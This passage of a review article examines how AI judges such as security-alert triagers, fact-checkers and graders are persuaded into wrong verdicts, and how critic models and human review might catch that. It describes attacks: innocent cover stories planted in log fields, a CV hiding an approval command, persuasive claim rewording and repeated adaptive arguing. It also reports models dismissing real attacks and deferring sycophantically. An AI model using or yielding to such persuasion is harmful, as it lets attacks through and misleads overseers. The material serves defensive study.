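# Critic steps and human review as defences against AI verdicts reached through persuasion

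## What a persuaded verdict is, and what the two checks are meant to do

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are now also used to decide cases. A model reads the file on a case and reaches a *verdict*, for example that a security alert is harmless, a claim is true or a supplier complies with its contract. Part of the file often comes from somebody with a stake in the outcome, who can argue the model into a mistake. To guard against this, an operator can add two checks: a second model that challenges each verdict, and a person who reviews the case.

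In computer security, for example, companies run software that raises an alert when activity on their network looks suspicious. Most alerts are false alarms and analysts can read only so many in a day, so a model sorts them first. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network, planted attacks in it and had language models sort the alerts. The model received an alert, up to 25 of the logged events behind it and background on the people and machines involved, and was told to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more, the alert closed and left the analysts' queue. Attackers write the text in some of the fields, and when one of these fields contained a plausible innocent explanation, the model sometimes closed an alert on a real attack.

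The *persuader* is the attacker, anyone who gains from a wrong verdict and writes some of the material that the system or the reviewer reads. The *first model* examines the case and proposes the verdict. In this set-up, nothing checked that verdict afterwards.

Now suppose the same alert goes through a fuller system, such as AIDA, the alert-sorting system that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built and tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). The first model can request searches of the company's logs, and it must commit to a verdict and state the evidence it relies on before any challenge begins. It reads the innocent explanation, finds no evidence against it and proposes "benign".

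The proposal goes to the *critic*, a second model (or a second step of the same model) that is asked to challenge it. AIDA's critic receives the proposed verdict, the first model's confidence and the retrieved evidence, but not the first model's private reasoning. It cannot run its own searches. It can object that something in the record contradicts the verdict, or that a particular missing record could change the verdict. Here a good objection would be that nothing outside the field containing the explanation confirms it.

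An *adjudicator*, either a model or a fixed rule, then decides between the proposed verdict and the challenge. In AIDA it is a model that sees both, along with the evidence, and can settle the case or order another round of searching. It requires more evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. Finally, a *human reviewer* examines the case and can overturn the verdict. AIDA's analysts receive only the alerts that the system passes on, 18.4% of them in the main test, so if an explanation persuades the adjudicator to close an alert, no analyst sees it. With human review of every case, a person checks the closed alerts too.

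Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on replayed logs of a staged attack and planted no persuasive text in them. Their figures are evidence about how these roles correct ordinary mistakes, which is a different and probably easier job than correcting verdicts reached through persuasion.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Persuasion* means moving a judge to a conclusion by argument, framing or a false account, without commanding it. *Instruction injection* is text in the case material that tries to command the model, such as an order to ignore its rules. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the standard example of a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application inside a CV that a model will score. This can work because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. They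 receive both as one stretch of text and predict what comes next.

A perfect boundary between instructions and data would stop the CV trick but not the attack in the security case, because the innocent explanation is data, it sits where data belongs, and the model has to read it to do its job. When Canale appended fixed commands to the attacker's fields, the lighter of two Google models changed one verdict and the stronger changed none. Innocent explanations worked much more often. Of the 27 attack cases that the lighter model would otherwise have kept open, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The 56% figure is for an *adaptive persuader*, who sees the outcome of each attempt and tries again with changed material. The fixed commands were not revised and retried in this way, so 22% is the fairer comparison.

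Real attacks mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to deceive employees. A filter for these attacks then has to detect lies, often without the context that would expose them.

*Ordinary error* is a wrong verdict reached without persuasion. Canale's lighter model closed 19 of 46 attack cases before anyone added text to them, and counting those as persuasion would badly inflate the result. A paired test can separate the two. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice question twice, once after a neutral sentence and once after an appeal for a wrong answer. A model was persuaded if it answered correctly after the neutral sentence but wrongly after the appeal. If it was wrong both times, it did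 not know the answer. In the four open model families they examined, successful persuasion appeared inside the network as a jump from the right option to the wrong one rather than a gradual shift.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user in order to please them. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly identifies a man as a musician, then calls him a poet after the user doubts the answer without giving a reason. In a second example, a model rightly changes its answer. It credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects itself after receiving a reference note on Max Bruch's concerto.

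The two differ in the support for the change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for judging that support as it stood when the model changed its answer, regardless of which answer was correct, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can be right. They also doubt that pleasing the user explains much of sycophancy. Models deferred to a user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, and they deferred more often to sources described as reliable. On this account, sycophancy and persuasion are closely related because in both the model gives a claim in the text more weight than its support deserves.

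That makes resistance on its own a poor goal. In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet, although the suggestion was correct on half of the questions. Opus mostly resisted suggestions from either source, whereas a discriminating model would score low on the first measure and high on the second. Ma and colleagues produced the same trade-off by training. When they trained a small Llama model to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, it gave in to pressure without evidence 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself on real evidence about 50 points less often.

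Selective reporting is a borderline case of persuasion. For example, a supplier's report might truthfully list the eleven inspections the supplier passed but omit the twelfth, which it failed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models as fact-checkers, puts such claims in a separate category from "supported" and "refuted", and *JANUS* (2026) connects them with psychological research on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. It seems right to count the report as persuasion, since the supplier chose what to include and the missing inspection would have changed the verdict. But the model may have weighed everything it saw properly and failed only by not looking further.

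Models are bad at noticing this sort of gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of model judge on AI-written clinical notes. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling a note with added or altered content from its clean version, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something had been left out, where 0.50 is chance. A critic has a chance of catching the omission in the supplier's report if it can ask for the full inspection list, but it will pass the report if it can only look for contradictions.

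### Where persuasion gets in

Persuasion can enter most obviously through the case material, such as the attacker's field in the security log, the supplier's report or the wording of a claim being checked. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a claim persuasively, without changing whether it was true, could substantially reduce the accuracy of automated fact-checkers.

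An AI judge can also be persuaded when the party under judgement can reply. OpenAI's example is a refund desk, where a customer can insist that an earlier refund never arrived. The nearest measurements come from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, in which Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six models over several turns and tested their answers separately after each one. By the fourth turn, the basic appeals had moved GPT-4o-mini from right to wrong on 16% of general-knowledge questions and 57% of medical ones. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, mostly gave way at the first turn. These rates will not transfer to a refund desk, because the study used old models and yes-or-no questions, with no money at stake. But a right of reply still gives the persuader several attempts within a single case.

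Persuasion can enter a third way, through the AI's own explanation to the human reviewer. If the first model accepts the attacker's account and writes a tidy explanation of why it considers the activity routine, the reviewer reads the attacker's story in the system's words, perhaps without opening the field it came from. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to follow a machine's recommendation and check it less than they should, makes the reviewer more likely to accept that story. Tsegai and colleagues chose language models partly because an analyst can inspect and override a written rationale, but they left the question of how analysts actually use one for later work.

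### Judging better and being stricter

A *false clearance* is a wrong verdict in the persuader's favour, which closes a real attack as harmless or passes a false claim as true. A *false rejection* is a wrong verdict against a sound case. For alerts, "rejection" means passing the alert to an analyst as a suspected attack. *Net correction* is the number of wrong verdicts a review step corrects, minus the number of right verdicts it makes wrong.

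The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases, of which 100 are bad and 900 are sound. The first row shows the results of a first model, which clears 40 of the bad cases and rejects 45 of the sound ones.

| Arrangement | False clearances (of 100 bad) | False rejections (of 900 sound) | Wrong verdicts in all | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 40 | 45 | 85 | – |
| Plus a critic that rejects a fifth of cleared cases at random | 32 | 216 | 248 | 8 − 171 = −163 |
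| Plus a stricter critic | 20 | 180 | 200 | 20 − 135 = −115 |
| Plus a critic that judges better | 20 | 36 | 56 | 34 − 5 = +29 |

The random critic has no information about any case, yet false clearances still fall from 40 to 32 when it is used. A drop in false clearances, reported alone, is therefore no evidence that a critic can tell a bad case from a sound one.

The last two critics leave the same 20 bad cases cleared, so they would look equal in a report that gave only that column. The stricter one does this by objecting often, which also turns 135 sound cases into false rejections. The better one corrects 20 false clearances and 14 false rejections, and overturns five correct verdicts.

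A stricter critic can still be the better choice. Net correction counts every error equally, but a missed attack may do far more harm than wasting half an hour of an analyst's time. The stricter critic makes 135 more false rejections and 20 fewer false clearances, so it does less harm overall if one false clearance is worse than about seven false rejections. But an operator might get the same result without a critic by lowering the first model's threshold for raising the alarm. A fair comparison therefore tests whether the critic leaves fewer false clearances than a lower threshold would at the same number of false rejections. Canale ranks detection methods in this way, by how many attacks each finds within ten false alarms a day. The limit matters because a method's detection rate can depend heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. One simple method found 73% of attacks with 4,640 false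 alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 a day.

A review step can make a model more suspicious and less accurate. Tsegai and colleagues had a model review its own verdicts on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. It changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, a net loss of 63 correct verdicts. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, and the study's counts imply that the number of attacks caught fell by six.

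### Why a second look might help

The argument for layers is that a second look can catch what the first one missed. Tsegai and colleagues found some support for this when they ran five ways of organising a single model's investigation over the same 225 attack alerts. The best caught about 60% of the alerts, but 199 (88%) were caught by at least one of the five, because they missed different cases.

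All of this depends on the layers not failing on the same cases. The figure that matters is the *joint miss rate*, the share of bad cases that pass every layer. Two checks that each miss a fifth of bad cases can have a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to a fifth, depending on how far their misses overlap. All five approaches missed the same 26 attacks. AIDA, which has a separate critic and adjudicator, caught 23 of those, so most were detectable. In a second test, on a different attack, AIDA missed one alert. The first model's search had returned nothing beyond the original alert, and the critic and adjudicator, working from the same limited record, agreed with the first model's verdict.

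A persuader strains this condition more than bad luck does, because every layer that reads the same field sees the same persuasive story. Results from Canale's complete system hint at what helps. The system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let a model decide the rest, while an adaptive persuader wrote a cover story into every field it controlled. The model closed the targeted alert in two of seven attacks, but all seven still reached an analyst because each had set off another alert that the persuader could not touch. Seven attacks are far too few to estimate a success rate, but those other alerts gave the system evidence outside the persuader's control. A critic or reviewer who sees only the persuader's text and the first model's summary of it has no such evidence.

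## Measuring how easily the first model is persuaded

A tester can measure how often persuasion changes the first model's verdict by running the same case with and without persuasive text and counting the verdicts that change. The harder part is making sure that the persuasion caused the change, and that a model with a low count can still correct a real mistake.

### The test, step by step

The tester starts with cases whose correct verdicts are known independently of the file, for example because the tester planted an attack or holds a separate inspection report. The set needs sound cases as well as bad ones, because honest people also plead their case, and a model that treats every plea as a sign of guilt will reject them.

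The model then judges each case without persuasion. If it clears a bad case at this stage, that is an ordinary error, and the case drops out of the count. The prompt and the model need to stay the same from here on. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. A more detailed prompt lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and swapping one model for another shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Many persuasion effects are smaller than these shifts, so a tester who changes the prompt halfway through could easily mistake the effect of the new prompt for an effect of persuasion.

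The next step is to write the persuasive text. It may contain a false statement, and in an alert or an audit it usually will, but it must not change the correct verdict or the rest of the record, and this needs to be checked. Leite and colleagues had a model reword claims with 23 techniques known from propaganda research, then gave an annotator 690 of the reworded claims with the evidence but not the original claims. Eight techniques changed the claim or made it uncheckable so often that the researchers dropped them. The plain version should also have filler in place of the appeal, like the neutral sentence that Sun and colleagues used.

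The tester compares the two verdicts case by case, because overall accuracy would stay the same if ten correct verdicts became wrong and ten wrong ones became correct. If the model answers in free text, the tester also needs a rule for what counts as giving way. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has a workable one. A polite reply or a clarifying question passes if it doesn't endorse the wrong claim, but a reply fails if it retreats into saying that both sides may have a point. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate checks that asked only for a yes or no, and they left these checks out of the conversation so that later turns would not be affected. Such checks can catch a model that rejects an appeal in words but still gives the persuader's answer when asked directly.

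If the verdict changes, the tester removes the persuasive text and asks again, but leaves in whatever the model wrote while the text was there, such as its case notes, since a later step may rely on them. A fresh session would contain no trace of the text and would only repeat the plain run. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured something similar by placing eight unrelated exchanges between the persuasion and the second question. A GPT model and a Mistral model made lasting changes of stance on a controversial claim more often with every persuasion tactic than with none. A Llama model made lasting changes most often when no tactic was used, so a tester without that control would have wrongly blamed persuasion for them.

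So far, a model that never changes its mind does well on the test, so the tester also takes cases that the model got wrong and gives it a true correction. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, did this for ten models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after a wrong suggestion (*F*) and how often it adopted the right answer after a correct suggestion (*U*). *Selectivity* is the difference, *U* − *F*. The table gives results for five of the models.

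| Model | Left a right answer (*F*) | Accepted a correction (*U*) | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |

GPT-4o-mini would rank first if models were judged only on resisting wrong suggestions, but it also refused two thirds of the correct ones. SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, right or wrong. The acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions both need reporting, because models that behave very differently can show a similar difference between the two.

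The suggestions in this design came without evidence, so a correct one had no more support than a wrong one. Selectivity here therefore mainly measures whether a model recognises the right answer once it is suggested. A better test for a system that judges cases would correct it with conclusive evidence, such as the log record that proves an alert harmless.

Finally, the tester repeats the test with an adaptive persuader and reports the number of tries. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, allowed eight tries at each of 50 factual questions and wiped the target model's memory after every try. DeepSeek-Chat served as persuader, target and judge. A persuader that varied its approach at random and remembered nothing got the target to give the wrong answer at least once on 48 of the 50 questions. One that studied each failure and revised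 its approach succeeded on 45. Fifty questions are too few to show whether the two persuaders differ, but the results give no sign that revision helped.

If each try independently had a one-in-three chance of success, at least one of eight tries would succeed 96% of the time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, as the results of Canale's adaptive persuader also suggest. The report should also state whether the model remembers earlier tries. Cai argues that a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing to stay consistent, so one long conversation can make it look safer than eight fresh submissions would. The judge in that study also classed between 15% and 21% of the successes as the model playing along with a premise rather than accepting the false claim.

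### Working out the rate from a small sample

Suppose a tester has 80 planted attacks, and the first model correctly flags 50 of them in the plain run. The tester runs those 50 twice more, once with neutral filler and once with a persuasive innocent explanation. The model clears 14 of them (28%) with the explanation and 3 (6%) with the filler. The tester can attribute the difference of 22 percentage points to persuasion.

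The subtraction matters because a model may answer the same question differently each time. How often it does so depends on the model and its settings. Nee and colleagues ran three small models on their own machines with randomness switched off, and each repeated its plain answer on more than 99% of questions. Commercial models can change their answers even with randomness switched off.

For the uncertainty range, the tester needs to know how the two runs overlap. Say that 12 cases changed only with the persuasive text, one changed only with the filler, two changed both times and 35 never changed. Call the first number *b*, the second *c* and the number of cases *n*:

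difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (12 − 1) / 50 = 0.22

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(13 − 2.42) / 50 ≈ 0.065

The usual 95% range is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 9 to 35 points. This formula is only approximate with counts this small, and a common correction, which adds half a case to each of the four groups, gives 8 to 34. So the tester knows that persuasion works on this model, but not whether it changes one verdict in eleven or one in three. With 200 cases in the same proportions, the range would be 16 to 28 points.

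A result with no flips needs the same caution. If a model flips on none of 50 cases, its true flip rate could still be as high as about 6% (a rule of thumb is three divided by the number of cases). Trying five texts on each case doesn't produce 250 independent results, because a case that is easy to misjudge with one text is probably easy to misjudge with the others. Nee and colleagues therefore kept all the phrasings of a question together when they calculated their ranges.

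The 22 points exclude the 30 attacks that the model cleared without any persuasion. An operator has to worry about those too, and should report them next to the flip rate.

### Pleading with a grader

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of maths problems. Maths suits this test because persuasion doesn't change whether a calculation is correct. They took up to 100 problems from each of six collections, had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, and had people check that a reader could follow the reasoning. Fourteen models then graded each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive appeal. The study used seven kinds of appeal, including flattery and pity.

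Most of the judges gave higher marks to some of the solutions that came with an appeal, but the rises were usually small. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, raised its marks by at most 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. The only large rises, of 43% and 53%, came from a very small Llama model on a set of just 40 problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting mark seems more worrying than the rises, because 3.88 out of 5 is generous for a wrong solution with no appeal attached, even allowing for the marks that graders could award for clarity.

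The appeals barely changed the marks given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and most of the changes were downwards. Across the 42 combinations of seven appeals and six collections, GPT-4o's average mark rose in 14 and fell in 28, while GPT-4o mini's rose in roughly a quarter. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable. They count any rise as a success and average the size of the rises over the successes only. By that standard, a judge whose marks varied at random would look vulnerable about half the time. Their conclusion still has some merit, because a persuader would choose the appeals that work, and one of the seven raised GPT-4o's marks on five of the six collections, by up to 4.2%.

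The lower marks do not establish that GPT-4o recognised the pleading as an attempt at persuasion. Every solution in the study was wrong, so it is unknown whether the same sentences would also have lowered the marks of a correct solution. The results are also averages, whereas a verdict depends on whether a solution reaches the pass mark. An average rise of a tenth of a point could change no verdicts or many, depending on how many solutions are just below that mark.

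The effect carried over to direct comparisons. When a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba chose the better of two solutions to each of 100 problems, persuasive appeals raised one side's share of wins from 36% to at most 42%.

### Rewording a claim for a fact-checker

Leite and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a much larger scale. They took about 14,000 claims that Wikipedia evidence either supports or contradicts, from the FEVER and FEVEROUS collections, and reworded each with the 15 techniques that had passed their check. Three models labelled the claims true or false, sometimes from the claim alone and sometimes with the passages that settle it.

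Persuasive wording lowered the models' accuracy even when they had the correct evidence. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers had trained for the task, fell from 94% to 76% on FEVER when they reworded claims using a randomly chosen persuasion technique. Its accuracy was 91% on neutral paraphrases of the same claims, so rewording alone explains only a small part of the drop. A Llama model with no training on these collections fell by a similar amount, from 89% to 77%, so the training is unlikely to have caused the weakness.

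The table separates RoBERTa's two kinds of error, covering only claims the model had labelled correctly before the rewording. It lists FEVER first and FEVEROUS second.

| | Claim alone | With correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claims passed as true, random technique | 31%, 32% | 7%, 4% |
| True claims rejected, random technique | 22%, 30% | 39%, 45% |
| False claims passed as true, most damaging technique | almost 100% | 76%, 43% |
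| True claims rejected, most damaging technique | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Evidence removed most of the false clearances that a random technique caused, but it increased the false rejections. An operator who mainly fears false claims getting through might accept that trade, but it would help a persuader who wants a true claim rejected. False rejections may have increased partly because the models had to choose between "true" and "false", and so could not answer that they were unsure when a reworded claim no longer closely matched the evidence.

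The last two rows assume a persuader who can query the model and pick the worst of the 15 versions of each claim. They probably overstate the danger, because some of the collapse likely comes from rewordings that changed the claim. In the annotator's sample, about 10% of the versions made with the retained techniques did not keep their original label, mostly because the evidence could no longer settle them. If such failures were spread evenly and independently, about four in five claims would have at least one faulty version among the 15, and a persuader searching for the worst version would tend to find it.

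In another respect, the figures understate the effect of persuasion, because the researchers gave the model the right evidence. A working fact-checker has to find that evidence, using the claim as its search query. Random persuasive rewording reduced the share of the right evidence among the top five search results by 17 percentage points on FEVER with a keyword search, and by 8 points with a search that matches meaning.

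### Arguing a model out of a fact it knows

Research on persuasion over several turns goes back to a 2023 study, *The Earth is Flat because...*, in which Xu and colleagues got models to assert false claims like the one in its title. They used four kinds of appeal: repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the experiment, starting with those four appeals, and also varied the apparent speaker, the style of the message and the character assigned to the model.

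Their 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, to exclude those that were doubtful from the start. For the posts, high confidence doesn't establish that an answer is correct, because people disagree about what is hateful. They then gave each of six models up to four appeals for the wrong answer.

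Averaged over the three subjects, the basic appeals made GPT-4o-mini switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 28% of questions. The rate was 51% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 68% for the version ten times its size, 78% for Llama 3.3-70B, 80% for Mistral 7B and 97% for the smallest Llama. These rates slightly understate the problem because Huang and colleagues divided by all the questions, including those a model had got wrong before any appeal was made. The models were most easily persuaded on medical questions, where the average across all six was 82%.

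When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked for a confidence score with each answer, average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and GPT-4o-mini lost about 19 points overall. They had expected that the request might strengthen resistance, as stating an opinion can in people. The reason for the fall is unclear. Some working systems, including Canale's alert-sorter, ask for a confidence score, and their operators should include the request in the test because leaving it out could give too favourable a result.

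### Teaching a model to resist

An operator who finds a high flip rate can change the model's instructions or train it further. Changing the instructions has had mixed results. Hwang and colleagues told a Qwen judge to ignore attempts at persuasion, which weakened some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step before marking tended to make it easier to persuade, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports more success with a prompt to examine a message's logic and evidence and pick out unsupported claims, which reduced persuasion in several models.

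Huang and colleagues compared instructing models to keep correct answers with training them on 400 examples of their own failures. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer 60% of the time with neither, 95% with the instruction and 99% after training. Llama 3.3-70B kept its answer 13% of the time with neither and 39% with the instruction, but only 14% after training.

The 99% may not mean the problem is solved, because every argument in the experiment pushed towards a wrong answer. A model that had learned to ignore all arguments would score just as well. Huang and colleagues checked that the trained models still knew their facts, but a model can know its facts and still reject a correction. This doubt is especially serious for GPT-4o-mini, which refused most correct suggestions in the test by Nee and colleagues without any such training.

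*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training models only to resist persuasion cut the rate at which they adopted misinformation by 46 percentage points on average. But in a test with arguments in both directions, these models gave the right final answer on 65% of the questions where somebody argued against a right answer, and on only 22% of those where somebody argued against a wrong one. Training on both kinds of argument cut the rate of adopting misinformation by 38 points and gave the best overall accuracy.

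Later findings are less encouraging about whether a model can learn both lessons at once. Ma and colleagues found that improving one behaviour often worsened the other, even when they trained for both together. The two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network, though the amount of overlap varied between models and tasks. Prompts seem to have the same problem. Shapira and colleagues compared models with and without instructions against deferring to the user, and those that deferred less also tended to accept well-supported information less often. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the correlation was 0.90. Balanced training still seems the better option, but whichever remedy an operator chooses, a falling flip rate is weak evidence of improvement unless the model has also been tested on true corrections.

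### Newer models

Newer models have replaced every model in the experiments on graders, fact-checkers and factual beliefs, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. It is hard to say whether the rates for newer models would be higher or lower. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, reports from its review of earlier work that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. But in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the small Qwen was harder to persuade than the large one, and Hwang and colleagues found that an appeal was more likely to raise the marks given by a 70-billion-parameter Llama than those given by the 8-billion-parameter version. The same legal study points out that most research has one persuader talking to one model. The results may well differ when two parties argue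 against each other.

Recent models also differ in how well they resist persuasion. In the work of Shapira and colleagues, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 is as wide as many of the gaps between older models. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that in malware analysis, explicit commands changed none of 35 correct verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a false innocent account changed 30. It also found that a prompt demanding verification only partly helped, and that two other models mostly responded with lower severity or confidence.

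Upgrading the first model therefore doesn't remove the need to test it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as judges. The only robust improvement came between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, near the bottom of that range. Stronger judges were less swayed by the order and length of the answers, but none was entirely free of either bias. An operator who changes the first model should rerun the same cases, including those with true corrections, before relying on the old flip rate.

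## Building the critic step

The simplest critic step is to ask the first model to check its own verdict before acting on it. In Tsegai and colleagues' alert-sorting experiments, this did more harm than good. They designed AIDA, which has a separate critic and adjudicator, largely in response.

### When a model checks its own verdict

The researchers built a test environment, ALERT-BENCH, from four days of recorded network logs that include a staged attack. They replayed the logs through ordinary monitoring software, which raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. The model under test receives one alert, searches the logs for any other information it needs, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The main sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

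OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked the sample using five standard methods. In the simplest, it ran up to three searches and then answered. In ReAct, it chose each search based on the last result, and in Self-Consistency, it ran three such investigations and took a majority vote. The other two methods ended with a review. In Self-Refine, it criticised and revised its verdict, while in Chain-of-Verification, it wrote questions to check the verdict, answered them and then revised it. The simplest method did best but still missed 40.4% of the attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% and used more than six times as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill by).

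Judging by the records of these investigations, a possible cause is that the model treated an empty search result as a sign of innocence, although it shows only that one search found nothing. When every search came back empty, the model using ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. With four of the five methods, the model also based its dismissals on fewer successful searches than its escalations, even though a dismissed alert may never be checked again.

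Reviewing the verdict didn't fix this. Self-Refine, the self-review mentioned earlier, had a net correction of −63. In 74 of its 95 changes, it found no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification did worse, correcting 25 verdicts and making 132 wrong, for a net correction of −107. A persuaded model is probably even worse at reviewing itself, since the text that convinced it is still in its context, along with its own statement that the activity is harmless.

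### A fresh context or a different model

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed opening a new session and giving the reviewer the finished work without the conversation that produced it. A larger follow-up by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), weakens the case for this. It used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that matched a planted error. The model that had written the pieces scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. A second pass in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%. Using a separate context takes little effort, so it is still a sensible default, but operators have little reason to expect much from it alone.

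Using a different model as the critic may help more. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small Google model attempt 100 olympiad maths problems, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then each accepted or rejected the same solutions without seeing the solver's conversation, and the solver could revise rejected solutions once.

| Reviewer | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Corrected after revision | Made wrong after revision | Net correction |
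|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the solver | 18 | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Mid-sized model from another developer | 1 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Weak model from a third developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same-model reviewer rejected 85% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% for the mid-sized model, but it also rejected 18 correct ones. The solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other three. Net correction would have been worse if the solver had followed the reviewer more often. With 100 problems, the difference between +6 and +12 could be chance, though the difference in mistaken rejections could not. The mid-sized model's results look better than they should because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The weak model, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed nothing as a reviewer and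 doubled the cost.

Song's results are consistent with this. Together, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors, whereas two reviews by the original model found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight reviewer from another developer had no advantage over the original model.

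It is hard to say in general how independent two models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of other models' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things, so their findings are compatible, but they do not give an operator a usable number. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found that, in its fact-checking system, an auditing model from another family was no more independent of the original judge than one from the same family.

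The critic doesn't always need to be the stronger model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but a stronger checker helped on open-ended factual questions. An operator could reasonably choose a model from another developer that can do the first model's job about as well, then count how many errors the two share on the operator's own cases. None of these experiments included a persuader, so they show how far models share ordinary mistakes, but not whether the same false story would convince them both.

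### What the critic reads

AIDA's designers withhold the first model's private reasoning from the critic so that it doesn't start from that model's framing. The worry is reasonable, because in one task in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), almost every judge that wrongly endorsed a proposal had adopted the proposal's framing. Pavlíček and colleagues withhold more from their auditor, which reads a quotation and states what it establishes without knowing whether the model that chose the quotation thought it supported or contradicted the claim. They cite earlier research in which showing a model judge a score moved the judge's own score towards it, even when the judge was told to disregard it.

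There is little direct evidence that withholding the first model's reasoning from the critic helps. When Song hid the original request from reviewers, F1 rose by two or three points for the two weaker models and not at all for the strongest, and Song didn't test whether those rises were more than chance. Hiding a request may also have a different effect from hiding reasoning. Some mistakes are visible only in the reasoning, so a critic that can't see it will miss them. AIDA has a workable compromise in which the first model must cite the records that support its verdict. The critic can then check each claim against its source without reading the model's reasoning.

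### Assessing a verdict or attacking it

An operator can ask the critic whether a verdict is sound or tell it to find the verdict's flaws. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared the two instructions in criminal law. Their main dataset holds 3,412 South Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. The model reads the facts as the prosecution described them and decides whether the defendant is guilty. This is fairly close to a verdict reached through persuasion, because one party supplied the account. A false guilty verdict favours that party, so it corresponds to a false clearance.

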